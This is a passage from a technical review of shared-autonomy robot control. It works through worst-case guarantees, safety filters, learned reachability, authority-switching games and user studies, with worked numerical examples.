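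A designer can also recover much of the user's lost authority without trusting the user. Scaling down the joystick input allows the user a larger share of control, and limiting the number of interferences shortens the guaranteed time. A filter recovers more authority, because a user who drives straight to the doorway never notices it. However, users who wander lose control when the spare time runs out.

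Planning for a hostile human restricts the robot much more when the person is driving a separate car, because the robot can't filter their commands. Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, call the adversarial model "prohibitively conservative" in this setting, because a robot car would have to keep a very large distance from other drivers.

Their alternative falls between trusting the other driver and treating them as hostile. It assumes that the other driver may do anything while they can still be sure of avoiding a crash. Once they can't, they take a *backup action* from a set that the designer specifies in advance. In the tests, this meant braking at least half as hard as the robot would, while steering up to 18 degrees either way. The robot's own backup action was to brake in a straight line. Before each move, a program works out where the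 two cars could end up if both switched to their backup actions right after it. The robot makes the move only if the cars would always stop without touching, and otherwise it brakes. This kind of check is called *shielding*.

Suppose a car is approaching a crossing at 10 metres per second, and its driver will brake at 3 metres per second squared or more if necessary. The car can stop within 17 metres, so the robot may start to cross when it is 20 metres away. A hostile driver could instead accelerate at the same rate and arrive in 1.6 seconds, so a robot that plans for this would have to clear the crossing by then or wait. But if the driver takes a second to react, the car needs 27 metres to stop, and the guarantee fails unless the designer has allowed for the delay.

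With simulated drivers, the shielded robot never crashed and was only slightly slower than a robot that ignored other traffic. When 18 people drove the other car with a keyboard, there were some crashes. Inala and colleagues had tuned the shield to be as aggressive as the simulated drivers allowed and encouraged the participants to race the robot while putting safety first. They suggest tuning the shield to data from real drivers instead.

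In a shared wheelchair, the backup action could be letting go of the joystick, which is enough for the chair to reach its goal even with a human share of 0.5. The guarantee would not cover a user whose hand has frozen on the joystick.

### Two cups and a wrong guess

None of this helps if the robot has the wrong goal. Suppose a robot arm faces two cups 30 centimetres apart. Its gripper starts 40 centimetres from each, and the human and the robot can each command up to 10 centimetres per second. The robot believes the user wants the left cup, and the human's share is 0.3. As on the open floor, the gripper approaches the left cup at 4 centimetres per second or more, so it arrives within 10 seconds whatever the user does.

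A user who has a tremor and wants the left cup needs a robot that reaches it whatever their hand does. But if the user wants the right cup, the same robot treats every push towards that cup as a disturbance and overcomes it.

With a human share of 0.7, the positions are reversed, as with the doorway and the lift. The better share depends on whether the robot or the user makes more mistakes. If the robot guesses the cup correctly 90% of the time, a share of 0.3 gets the user the right cup on 90% of attempts, however they steer. With a share of 0.7, the result depends on the user's steering. Someone who steers well enough on 99% of attempts does better with 0.7, while someone with a severe tremor who manages it on 60% does better with 0.3.

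The designer can also make the goal less specific. Suppose a filter guarantees that the gripper will reach *either* cup within 8 seconds. A user who steers straight to one of them arrives in 4 seconds, and the filter never intervenes. If the user lets go of the joystick, the robot waits 4 seconds and then moves to the cup it estimates is the more likely target. This estimate therefore matters much less when the user steers clearly.

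This still doesn't help someone who wants the spoon next to the cups. The designer could add the spoon to the list, and then everything else on the table, but each addition weakens the guarantee, until it ensures only that the gripper will reach some object, which is of very little use.

### Treating the robot's mistake as the disturbance

Another approach reverses the problem, treating the user's goal as the one to reach and the robot's mistake as the disturbance, to determine how far a mistaken robot can keep the user from that goal.

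Put the two cups on a line, with the gripper at s, the robot's cup at g and the user's cup at g*. Suppose each of them commands a speed proportional to the remaining distance, so that they slow down as they approach. The gripper comes to rest where the two commands cancel:

α(g* − s) + (1 − α)(g − s) = 0

This point is (1 − α)|g* − g| from the user's cup. At α = 0.3, with the cups 30 centimetres apart, the gripper stops 21 centimetres from the cup the user wants and 9 centimetres from the other.

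*SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) proves this bound and a tighter one for a robot arm that learns a user's daily tasks. The robot starts without a list of goals. After the user has steered it to the fridge several times, it recognises the start of the movement and takes over more of the work. When the user's commands are unfamiliar to the robot, it gives the user a larger share of control. The designer can set a minimum share, α_min, that the user always keeps.

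Let D be the distance between the familiar goal and the new one. If the robot is sure that the user wants the familiar goal, the error settles within

(1 − α_min)D

If it is less sure, the bound is

R × σ₁²/(σ₁² + σ₂²) × D

Here R is the robot's average share, σ₁ is the amount of random noise in the user's past commands, and σ₂ is the amount in their present ones. R shrinks rapidly as the goals move apart:

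R = exp(−D²/2S)/√(2πS), where S = σ₁² + σ₂²

Whenever R comes out above 1 − α_min, the minimum human share applies and the robot counts as sure.

For example, take a minimum human share of 0.3 and noise of 10 centimetres in both past and present commands:

| Distance between the cups | Average human share | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.30 | 7 cm |
| 23 cm | 0.30 | 16 cm |
| 24 cm | 0.33 | 8 cm |
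| 30 cm | 0.70 | 4.5 cm |
| 40 cm | 0.95 | 1 cm |

The worst case is therefore a new goal fairly close to a familiar one. If the cups are far apart, the robot detects the difference and hands back control. If they are almost touching, it makes little difference which one the robot heads for. In between, the user's commands look familiar enough for the robot to take over, but the cups are far enough apart for the mistake to matter. Jonnavittula and colleagues note that nearby goals also cause trouble for other shared-autonomy algorithms.

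The bound halves between 23 and 24 centimetres because the proof switches formulas there. An unsure robot takes over mainly when a noisy command happens to point towards the familiar cup. It therefore tends to replace the user's least helpful commands, and the second formula accounts for this.

In the second bound, precise steering in the past reduces the error because the robot learns exactly what the familiar task looks like. Surprisingly, noisy steering towards the new goal also reduces the error, because it looks less like the old task.

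The researchers checked the bounds by simulating a user moving a point along a line, with 10,000 runs for each new goal. The second bound closely matched the measured error, while the first was too pessimistic. They got similar results with a simulated user and a real Franka arm. In another test, an arm that had learned to open a drawer did not make it harder for a simulated user to reach for a new cup.

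The bounds describe average behaviour and don't limit how long reaching the goal can take. They also assume that the user's commands are centred on the goal, with random errors that cancel out over time, so they don't cover a hostile user. Even without hostility, if the user's hand always drifts to the left, the gripper settles further left than the bound allows for.

### Changing one's mind

*SARI* compares the latest command with past behaviour, so it can respond quickly when the user does something new. Many other systems add up evidence about the goal over time. In *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, Aronson and Short (2024) treat such systems as machines that the user has to control, and ask which movements the user can produce with them. Their analysis requires no assumption about how the user behaves.

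The algorithm analysed here comes from *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*. It has a fixed list of goals and uses each joystick command to update the probability of each one. In the version studied, the robot then takes the action that is best on average over the goals, weighted by their probabilities. The joystick affects the motors only through these probabilities, so if human and robot commands are viewed as being blended, the human's command has zero weight.

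Suppose each command towards a cup doubles the odds that the user wants it. Let L be the number of doublings in favour of the left cup. Each new command adds v, which is +1 for a push to the left and −1 for a push to the right:

L(t) = L(t − 1) + v(t)

Control engineers call a running total like this an *integrator*. After 20 commands towards the left cup, the odds are about a million to one in its favour. If the user then decides on the right cup, they need 20 commands towards it to bring the odds back to even. They would need 1,000 if they had already given 1,000 towards the left, and this number can grow without limit.

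The remedy is to let old evidence fade, by multiplying the previous total by a number k between 0 and 1:

L(t) = kL(t − 1) + v(t)

With k = 0.9, the total can never exceed 10, which corresponds to odds of about 1,000 to 1. Seven commands in the other direction are then enough to reverse the robot's estimate, however long the user has been steering to the left. But the estimate also weakens when the user has not changed their mind. If they let go of the joystick for 22 time steps, odds of 1,000 to 1 fall to about 2 to 1. Aronson and Short leave testing the remedy with users to future work.

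They also found a limit that fading evidence doesn't remove. In open space, the robot's direction is always a weighted average of the directions to its known goals. If the robot is outside the region enclosed by those goals, it moves towards that region whatever the user does. With two cups, the region is the line between them. A user who sees that the gripper is about to knock over a glass can't pull it back, because no probabilities for the two cups produce a backward movement.

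Once the gripper is on the line, the user can send it anywhere between the cups, but only by changing the estimated probability of each cup. If the estimate is 70% for the left cup and 30% for the right, the gripper heads for a point 9 centimetres from the left cup. Aronson and Short compare this indirect control to driving a car using only its cruise control. Some operators do learn to work around wrong assistance in this way.

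### Arranging objects so that the robot can tell them apart

One way to make nearby goals harder to confuse is to move them apart. *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Tung, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calculates how to arrange objects on a table so that the robot identifies the right one with at least a chosen probability.

The robot compares how efficient the user's path would be for each possible goal. For each goal, it adds the distance travelled so far to the distance remaining, and it treats the goal with the smallest total as the most likely. The *margin* for a wrong goal is its total minus the right goal's total, multiplied by a constant. If every margin is positive, the robot identifies the goal correctly.

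In the two-cup example, suppose the user moves the gripper 10 centimetres towards the left cup. The left cup is now 30 centimetres away and the right one 33.5, a difference of 3.5 centimetres. If the cups had been only 10 centimetres apart, the difference would have been 0.4 centimetres. Random joystick errors can easily reverse a difference that small.

The proof treats the joystick errors as Gaussian, meaning that they follow a bell curve, and approximates each margin as Gaussian too. If a margin has mean m and standard deviation d, the chance that the robot prefers that wrong goal is Φ(−m/d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the errors shift the gripper by about 1 centimetre in each direction, this gives

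| Distance between the cups | m/d | Chance of choosing the wrong cup |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 3.8 | less than 0.01% |
| 10 cm | 1.25 | 11% |

Limiting the risk to 5% requires m/d to be at least 1.64, so only the wider arrangement qualifies. When there are more objects, the method divides the permitted risk among the wrong goals. With eight objects, each of the seven wrong goals may contribute at most 0.7%, so m/d must be at least 2.45. A search program then looks for the layout that makes the two most easily confused objects as distinct as possible.

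Tung and colleagues tested the method in six simulated scenes. In the five scenes with two to five objects, the robot identified the goal every time in the optimised layouts, compared with 88% to 100% in random ones. It wasn't always faster with the optimised layouts. In one scene with three objects, it took 9.4 seconds instead of 6.9. With eight objects, the best layout did not meet the condition, so there was no guarantee. The paper gives conflicting accuracy figures for that scene: 54% for the optimised layout and 25% for random ones in one place, but 97% and 67% in another.

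A designer can combine this guarantee with a worst-case proof of arrival. If the robot identifies the cup correctly with 95% probability and then reaches it whatever the user does, the user gets the cup they wanted at least 95% of the time. But the robot then can't respond if the user changes their mind.

The noise model that Tung and colleagues call bounded is Gaussian, so it limits how often large errors occur but not how large they can be. The proof also assumes that the user's goal is on the robot's list and doesn't change, and that the user heads more or less straight for it. Someone who goes round a glass to reach the left cup may look as if they want the right one. The method depends on moving objects apart, which a wheelchair designer can't do with a doorway and a lift. Even when objects can be moved, people may not want to move them. The researchers note that people naturally keep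 similar things together, such as different kinds of tea, which makes them harder for the robot to tell apart.

### Games between teammates

Even when the human and the robot agree on the goal, they still have to decide who should be in control. The research on hostile takeovers that *Flip-Team* draws on began with *FlipIt* (2013), a game about secretly seizing control of a computer system. *FlipDyn* (2022) extended it to a system that moves, where one player tries to reduce a cost and the other to increase it. In 2025, Banik and Hovakimyan turned this into a cooperative game, *Flip Co-op*, by giving both players the same cost to reduce.

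Either the human or the robot is in control at any given time. Control passes from the human to the robot only when both agree. When the robot is in control, the human can try to take over alone, which costs h in effort and attention and succeeds with probability p. In *Flip-Team*, the attempt can fail because of interface delays, for example. If the robot also asks to hand over, at a cost of a, the handover always succeeds. Let D be how much lower the expected future cost would be with the human in control than with the robot in control.

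| What they do while the robot is in control | Expected saving |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The human overrides alone | pD − h |
| Both agree to hand over | D − h − a |

With h = 0.3, a = 0.2 and p = 0.7, doing nothing is best if D is below 0.43, overriding alone is best between 0.43 and 0.67, and an agreed handover is best above 0.67. If the reliability p of an override is below h/(h + a), which is 0.6 here, the middle range disappears and the human should never attempt one alone.

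The published rule differs from this table when p is low, because the proof omits the comparison between an agreed handover and doing nothing. At p = 0.3, the rule is to hand over whenever D is above 0.29. But a handover carries a penalty of 0.5, so it is worthwhile only when D is above 0.5.

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) instead uses p for the probability that the human will use their power to override, and proposes estimating it from the fraction of opportunities the person has taken. In a simulated task, a drone had to descend to a target height while p changed between 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4. The paper's method had a total cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the simulated human was always in control and 45.6 when the automation was. These are reductions of 6% and 11%, although the paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%.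 A simpler rule, which gave the human control whenever the drone was too far off target, had the highest cost, 55.3.

The simulation used a known cost and a value of p that the researchers chose by hand. If the estimate of p is too high, the robot may wait for an override that never comes. A low rate of overrides is also hard to interpret, because someone who can't reach the button looks the same as someone who is happy with the robot.

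A mistake in the shared cost function would be more serious. If the function rewards reaching the left cup and the user wants the right one, human control has a high cost, so the policy leaves the robot in charge. *Flip Co-op* includes a version for partly different aims, in which the human and the robot have separate costs, but the designer still has to know both. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest that an override probability below 1 may be a sign of disagreement, since it would be 1 if the human and the robot had exactly the same aims.

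None of these games guarantees that the robot reaches its goal. They find the cheapest way to share control under the stated costs.

### Estimating how the operator reasons about the robot

People may share the robot's goal but misjudge how much the robot will help. Economists describe this with *level-k* models, in which each player assumes the other reasons one step less than they do.

Suppose a person and a robot push a cart together. The ideal total push is 10 units, and the cost is the square of any shortfall plus the square of each one's effort. A person who ignores the robot pushes with 5 units, and the robot's best response is then 2.5. A person who expects 2.5 from the robot pushes with 3.75, and the robot's best response is then about 3.1. If they keep adjusting, both approach 3.3 units, where neither can lower the cost by changing only their own push. If the robot assumes that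 the person is ignoring it when they are really pushing with 3.75, it pushes with 2.5 units instead of about 3.1.

In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026) compute five such human policies in advance. While the person and the robot work together, a program compares the machine's actual motion with the motion each policy predicts. It assigns a higher probability to policies that predict well, and the robot chooses its best response to the weighted mixture of policies. The program doesn't need to measure the person's input directly.

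In a simulated balancing task, this reduced the robot's running cost by 40.1% compared with responding only to the most likely policy, and by 27.5% compared with averaging the robot's stored responses. Most of the reduction came from the robot doing less. The simulated human's effort rose by 4% and 8% respectively, which could be a poor tradeoff for someone who needs a robot because pushing is difficult.

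The simulated humans in this test used the same five policies that the method is designed to identify. A real person might do something else, and Ascencio Trejo and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't identify behaviour outside its list. Because the five probabilities always add up to 1, the program would describe such a person as a mixture of policies that don't fit. Errors in the model of the machine could also distort the result, because they look like differences in human behaviour.

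The method can let old evidence fade, but the balancing test kept all of it. The estimate was therefore an integrator like the one Aronson and Short analysed, and if someone changed how they worked with the robot, their new behaviour would have had to outweigh everything they had done before. All five policies also pursue the same known goal. If the person starts steering the arm towards the other cup, the program can only treat this as a different way of reaching the first one.

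## Computed guarantees and simulations

Most of the exact results so far concern simple machines, such as a chair on an open floor or in a corridor of five cells. For a more realistic machine, a designer usually has to approximate the winning set, learn it from data or test the controller in simulation, and each of these methods provides only part of the guarantee.

### Why exact solutions are scarce

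The standard way to solve the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation is to lay a grid over the possible states and calculate the value function V at every point. Each extra state variable multiplies the number of points. With 100 points per variable, the totals are:

| State variables | Example | Grid points | Memory at 8 bytes per point | One pass at a billion points per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Position and heading of a wheelchair | 1 million | 8 megabytes | 0.001 seconds |
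| 6 | Angles and speeds of a three-joint arm | 1 trillion | 8 terabytes | 17 minutes |
| 12 | Angles and speeds of a six-joint arm | 10²⁴ | 8 trillion terabytes | 32 million years |

A full solution takes many passes over the grid, one for each small time step back from the deadline. A coarser grid takes less computation but can miss important details. With 10 points per variable, a grid over twelve variables has only a trillion points, but in a room 10 metres wide the points are about a metre apart, and a doorway can fall between two of them.

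Grid methods can therefore handle only about six variables in practice, while methods that learn V with a neural network can handle many more. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) lists 14 studies, including one with 112 variables, most of them laser-scanner readings. But that study has no disturbance working against the robot, and the listed studies that do have one use at most 10 variables. A hostile human is such a disturbance, so the largest figures don't apply to worst-case shared autonomy.

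### Conservativeness, permissiveness and intervention

A designer can also take a finished controller and measure how much freedom it leaves its users. Zhou and Hauser, in *CPI*, define three measures for this, using four sets of states:

- R contains the states that the machine can reach from its starting states.
- K contains the states from which it can still get back to a known safe set.
- R_c and K_c are the same two sets when the shared controller is running and the user may give any input.

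*Conservativeness* is the fraction of the safe, reachable states that the controller withholds from the user:

C = 1 − vol(R_c ∩ K) / vol(R ∩ K)

Here vol means volume, which a program estimates by counting grid cells. Suppose a chair starts from rest in a corridor 5 metres long with a wall at each end. It can accelerate and brake at 1 metre per second squared, and its top speed is 1 metre per second. A controller that brakes for the walls just in time, but also limits the speed to 0.5 metres per second, has a conservativeness of 0.47, meaning that it prevents the chair from reaching nearly half of the safe combinations of position and speed.

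*Permissiveness* measures how much of the edge of the recoverable region the user can cross into states with no recovery:

P = vol(∂(R_c \ K_c) ∩ ∂K_c) / vol(∂(R_c ∩ K_c))

The symbol ∂ means the boundary of a set, and R_c \ K_c is the part of R_c outside K_c. Zhou and Hauser treat this ratio as an estimate of how likely a user is to reach an unsafe boundary. But a worst-case guarantee requires P to be exactly zero, because a hostile user needs only one place to cross. The ratio also depends on the units, because measuring position in centimetres instead of metres stretches some parts of the boundary more than others.

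*Intervention* is the average amount by which the controller changes the user's commands:

I = average of |u − h|² over all time steps of a set of drives

If the user commands a target position instead of a motor input, the formula uses the difference between the target and the machine's actual state.

The first two measures don't depend on the user because they allow for every possible input. But intervention depends on the drives in the sample. Someone who stays in the middle of the corridor may never notice a controller that constantly corrects someone else. The measure also assumes that every command is meaningful and worth following, so it counts correcting a slip the same as overruling a good decision.

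Low conservativeness doesn't guarantee much authority either. Suppose the liveness filter from the open floor is used in a hall 40 metres square, with the start and the doorway 10 metres apart in the middle. With a 25-second deadline, the user can visit only 28% of the floor, so the conservativeness is 0.72. With a 60-second deadline, the user can visit every part of the hall and the conservativeness is zero, but a user who wants the lift still can't stay there.

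To calculate the sets, Zhou and Hauser use *rapidly-exploring random trees*, which spread through the possible states as follows:

1. Start a tree at one of the machine's starting states.
2. Pick a random state and find the nearest state already in the tree.
3. From there, simulate several short drives with different user inputs, and mark every grid cell they pass through.
4. Add the end point closest to the random state to the tree.
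5. Repeat until the number of marked cells almost stops growing.

To find the recoverable states, the program starts from the safe set and works backwards in time. It only has to run the controller's code, so the method works even for controllers with no simple formula.

Zhou and Hauser tested this on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The user requests a cart position, and the controller moves the cart while keeping the pole up. Ten trees with 100,000 samples in total took about 30 minutes to find the states reachable without a controller, and filled 46.9% of the grid. An exact grid method took about two hours and filled 47.5%.

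The researchers compared three controllers. The regulator has no safety constraint and applies a force that grows with the distance from the target. The other two plan ahead, and every plan must end in a safe state. One changes the immediate command as little as possible, while the other follows the user's target as closely as it can over the whole plan.

| Controller | Conservativeness | Permissiveness | Intervention |
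|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator, weight 1 | 0.586 | 0.061 | 0.36 |
| Regulator, weight 10 | 0.381 | 0.153 | 0.32 |
| Regulator, weight 100 | 0.302 | 0.190 | 0.31 |
| Smallest change, 0.5 s ahead | 0.988 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Smallest change, 1 s ahead | 0.539 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Smallest change, 2 s ahead | 0.446 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Target following, 0.5 s ahead | 0.994 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Target following, 1 s ahead | 0.392 | 0 | 0.31 |
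| Target following, 2 s ahead | 0.071 | 0 | 0.32 |

A higher weight makes the regulator respond more strongly to the user, which gives the user more freedom but also more ways to drop the pole. Planning further ahead gives more freedom without this danger. With two seconds of planning, the target-following controller keeps the user out of only 7% of the safe, reachable states.

Average intervention reflects little of these differences, varying only from 0.31 to 0.40 while conservativeness ranges from 0.07 to 0.99. The regulator's intervention scores also leave out the consequences of its failures, because the researchers ended each drive when it left the permitted states. When they gave the target-following controller the user's future commands, intervention fell from about 0.32 to 0.24, but no real controller has this information.

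The zeros for the planning controllers follow from their design, provided that the program always finds a plan. Random trees alone could not prove these zeros, because the trees can miss a state that the user can reach. This limitation matters more for machines with more state variables. For a balancing robot with seven, Zhou and Hauser used a coarser grid and got permissiveness values of 0.52 to 0.54. They had no exact solution to check these values against, and found that the results depended on how many samples they took.

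### Searching for the worst human

A robot can also look for the worst human input while it is running. This is the purpose of the Monte Carlo method that Christie and Losey developed for their zero-sum game. If J is the robot's total cost, u is its plan for the next T steps and w is the human's, the robot looks for the plan that achieves

min over u of max over w of J(x, u, w)

The method starts from a linear-quadratic approximation, the kind of game that charges the human for effort, and improves the resulting plans by random search:

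1. Change the human's plan slightly at random. Keep the change if it raises the robot's cost, and occasionally even if it doesn't.
2. After a set number of such changes, change the robot's plan at random. Keep the change if it lowers the cost, and again occasionally if it doesn't.
3. Repeat both steps a set number of times, then carry out the plan. Search again at the next time step.

The search keeps a change that makes the plan worse by an amount s with probability exp(−βs). If β = 10, it keeps a change that is worse by 0.1 in 37% of cases and one that is worse by 1 almost never. Accepting slightly worse plans helps the search leave a plan that is better than its neighbours but worse than a very different one, such as one that passes a pillar on the other side.

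The designer can limit the modelled human by requiring

|w − ŵ|² ≤ λ

where ŵ is a prediction of what the human will do. At λ = 0, the robot relies on the prediction completely. As λ grows, it prepares for a wider range of behaviour.

The guarantee is a probability. For games in which the cost curves upwards in the robot's plan and downwards in the human's, the chance that the result lies within a distance ρ of the best plans approaches at least about

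1 − 2exp(−βρ²/2)

as the search gets longer. With β = 10, this is 99% for ρ = 1 but only 43% for ρ = 0.5. For other games the bound is looser. Being close to the best plan also doesn't rule out a collision. If the search misses the worst human response, the robot's plan will look safer than it is.

Christie and Losey ran 100 simulations in each of three settings. With two points moving on a plane, where the linear-quadratic game is exact, all the methods had similar costs. With two cars, the exact solution took over an hour to compute, and with two robot arms and 26 state variables, they could not compute it. In both of these settings, the Monte Carlo method had lower costs than the linear-quadratic approximations tested. It also took the least computing time in all three settings.

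In further simulations, a larger λ led to fewer collisions but longer routes. The robot usually had the fewest collisions when its model of the human was correct. A model in which people follow the robot made it keep its distance from them, which sometimes prevented it from reaching its goal.

The researchers also had 24 people walk around a room building a Lego tower while a small drone circled it. The drone came within half a metre of them significantly less often with the Monte Carlo method than with a linear-quadratic one, and completed a similar number of circuits. The participants weren't trying to obstruct the drone.

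The human in all these tests is a separate body near the robot. The mathematics also allows a shared joystick, because the designer can put the blend αh + (1 − α)r into the dynamics. λ would then limit how far the joystick input may differ from the predicted one. But the search evaluates fixed plans, so it could reject a goal that the robot can guarantee reaching only by re-aiming, as on the open floor with α = 0.3. Also, if α is above one half, the search would still return the best plan it found even though no plan can guarantee arrival, so the designer would need to check separately that a guarantee exists.

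### Filters learned from data

LatentSafe, the filter for an open bag of sweets in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learns from camera images. The researchers recorded 1,300 movements of a robot arm with a bag of Skittles. Of these, 1,000 were random, 150 lifted the bag safely and 150 spilled sweets. They used the recordings to train three neural networks:

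- a *world model*, which predicts how the scene will change after an action
- a classifier, which recognises a spill
- a value function, which estimates whether the robot can still avoid one

If z is the world model's compressed description of the scene and ℓ is the classifier's score, the exact value function would satisfy

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(next z after action a) }

A positive value here means safe, the reverse of the convention in the earlier sections. The value is low if sweets have already spilled or if every available action leads to a spill.

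An operator steered the arm with a virtual-reality controller. Fifteen times a second, the filter predicted the result of the operator's command and replaced the command if the predicted value was 0.3 or less. When the operator held the bag by its closed end, the filter blocked a sharp upward pull and slowed sideways movements. When the operator held it by the open end, the filter didn't intervene. The paper doesn't report how many attempts succeeded.

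The researchers counted spills with automatic controllers. They deliberately trained one controller to lift the bag badly, and it spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four attempts, a single sweet spilled. The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer.

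One test of how much accuracy a learned filter loses used a simulated car with three state variables, for which a grid gives the exact answer. The learned value function wrongly classed 0.3% of all states as safe. Starting from 250 states where the exact controller always avoids the obstacle, the learned controller hit it in 10 cases. An exact winning set has no such errors. These errors may matter little if the user rarely reaches the states where they occur, but a hostile user could steer for those states.

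The training method can cause errors of its own. To make the learning converge, the researchers use a discounted version of the equation:

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(next z after action a) }

where γ is slightly below 1. Suppose a spill has become unavoidable but is still k steps away, and the classifier gives +1 before the spill and −1 after it. The true value is −1, but the discounted value is 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, this is positive if the spill is seven or more steps away, so the filter would class a doomed state as safe. Raising γ to 0.98 extends the warning to 34 steps, or about 2.3 seconds at 15 steps per second. A threshold above zero, like the 0.3 used here, also helps. The researchers acknowledge that their filter has no formal guarantee, since errors in all three networks can combine.

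*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026) applies the same approach to a walking robot, the Unitree G1. The filter changes only the robot's forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate, so it doesn't have to model 29 joints. In simulation, a filter using both a camera and a laser scanner reduced the collision rate from 0.49 to 0.18. The success rate without a filter was 0.55, which is slightly inconsistent with the 0.49 collision rate, because a successful run can't include a collision and the two rates add up to more than 1.

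Li then tested the real robot in ten arrangements with a bin close to its path. Without a filter, the robot hit the bin every time. With the combined filter, the collision rate was 20% at first, and 10% after further training on 157 drives that people steered by remote control. One collision in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 45%. A program directed the robot towards a waypoint in these tests, so they don't show how well the filter would work with a human operator.

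A designer does not need to learn V when a distance is enough to describe the danger. The humanoid in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, also from November 2026, uses a barrier function to keep its tool at least 5 centimetres from the wrong switch and the walls. This rule is easier to inspect than a neural network, but it still relies on the robot's sensors to locate the switches. The researchers kept the power off, so they could not test how an electric arc would affect the robot.

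### A barrier that relies on predicting the joystick

Sambhus, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance*, blend a person's joystick commands with those of a planner that steers a four-legged robot. The human share is 0.7, and rises to 0.9 when the person moves the joystick. The planner uses a barrier function b, which is the distance to the centre of an obstacle minus 0.5 metres, and requires

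b at the next step ≥ 0.9 × b now

The planner checks this condition on the blended command αĥ + (1 − α)r, where ĥ is a predicted joystick input, but the robot executes αh + (1 − α)r, where h is the actual input. If the person does something unexpected, the robot can break the condition even though the plan satisfied it. The planner may also break the condition, at a penalty, when it can't find a plan that satisfies it. Sambhus and colleagues therefore don't claim an unconditional guarantee against collisions.

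A perfect prediction would not be enough either. Suppose the robot is 0.6 metres from an obstacle's centre, so b is 0.1 metres. With ten steps per second, it may approach at no more than 0.1 metres per second. If the person pushes towards the obstacle at 0.4 metres per second and the planner commands the same speed away from it, the robot approaches at 0.32 metres per second with a human share of 0.9, and at 0.16 with a share of 0.7. Both speeds are too high, and the condition holds only if the share is at most 0.625. At the edge of the safe set, where b is zero, the share can be at most one half, as on the open floor. Guler and colleagues avoid this problem by applying their barrier conditions after the blend, when the actual joystick input is known.

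Ten people completed 50 trials with the real robot, some with manual control and some with assistance. The robot never touched an obstacle. Assistance halved the operators' effort but did not make the robot measurably safer. On average, its closest approach to an obstacle's centre was 0.44 metres with assistance and 0.45 without, both closer than the 0.5-metre limit allowed. Errors in locating the obstacles may explain part of this.

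In simulation, the researchers varied how erratically the operator steered. With the most erratic operator, the robot reached its target in five of ten manual trials and all ten assisted ones. With the most consistent operator, it entered the 0.5-metre zone in all ten manual trials and none of the assisted ones. Making the barrier condition strict helped little, because inside the zone the program failed to satisfy it in about 60% of steps and the robot carried out the plan anyway. Updating the prediction from the person's actual commands helped more, reducing the typical prediction error by up to 66%.

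### Counterexamples and untested inputs

Simulations can estimate averages, such as how often a controller intervenes or how much longer a journey takes. One simulated crash is enough to disprove a claimed guarantee for the simulated machine, but runs without a crash are weaker evidence. At 95% confidence, ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. Even then, the result applies only to users who steer like the simulated ones.

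Suppose a chair hits a pillar only if the user pushes left for the first ten steps. A simulated user who chooses at random between left, right and straight ahead does this on average once in 59,049 runs, so 1,000 runs have less than a 2% chance of revealing the fault. A hostile user can cause the crash every time. Searching for bad inputs, as the Monte Carlo method does, is much more likely to find the fault than random steering, but a search that finds nothing may still have missed a harmful input. A proof has to cover every possible input sequence, and a chair that reads one of three joystick positions ten times a second can receive about 5 × 10⁴⁷ of them in ten seconds.

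Simulations could also test what happens when the robot has the wrong goal, but this requires a simulated user with a different goal. Sambhus and colleagues gave the operator and the planner the same target, and guided the simulated operator along waypoints from the planner's route. This made it easier to compare erratic and consistent steering, but it removed any disagreement about where to go. For the wheelchair, a designer could give the planner the doorway as its goal and the simulated user the lift, then count how often the user reaches the lift and can stay there.

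## Experiments with human operators

Experiments with people measure things that proofs and simulations leave out, such as whether an operator feels in control or steers differently once the robot starts helping. These experiments are much weaker as tests of a worst-case guarantee, because nearly all participants try to help the robot succeed.

### Racing drivers and two kinds of filter

Oh and colleagues tested two safety filters on 83 people in a realistic racing simulator. The participants used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a BMW around the Silverstone circuit, where a slower car tempted them to overtake. Of the participants, 29 drove with the researchers' "human-centred" filter, 29 with a least restrictive filter, which the researchers call a last-resort filter, and 25 with no filter.

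The human-centred filter solves this problem 30 times a second:

minimise |u − h|² subject to Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x)

The driver's steering, throttle and brake command is h, and the command the car executes is u. V(x) is the safety margin, the closest the car will come to the edge of the track or the other car if it is driven as safely as possible from then on. Q(x, u) is the same margin if the car first executes u for one step. The researchers set γ to 0.7, so each command can use up at most 30% of the margin. A driver with a margin of 1 metre could reduce it to 70 centimetres in one step and to 49 in the next. After seven steps, which take less than a quarter of a second, 8 centimetres would remain. The filter therefore still acts late, but it can begin with a small correction instead of a complete override.

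To find u, a program tries 2,000 mixtures of the driver's command and the safest known command, and picks the one with the largest share of the driver's command that meets the condition at that moment. The researchers restricted the search to these mixtures because relying on the learned estimate of Q alone gave less safe results. Arrows on the screen showed drivers how the filter was changing their commands.

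Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then for ten minutes with their group's filter, then for another five minutes without help. The researchers told all the participants that they might get AI assistance in the middle session, including the group that got none. This allowed for any placebo effect. In the middle session, the human-centred filter compared with the alternatives as follows:

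| Outcome | Compared with no filter | Compared with the last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | Significantly less often | No significant difference |
| Collisions | No significant difference | No significant difference |
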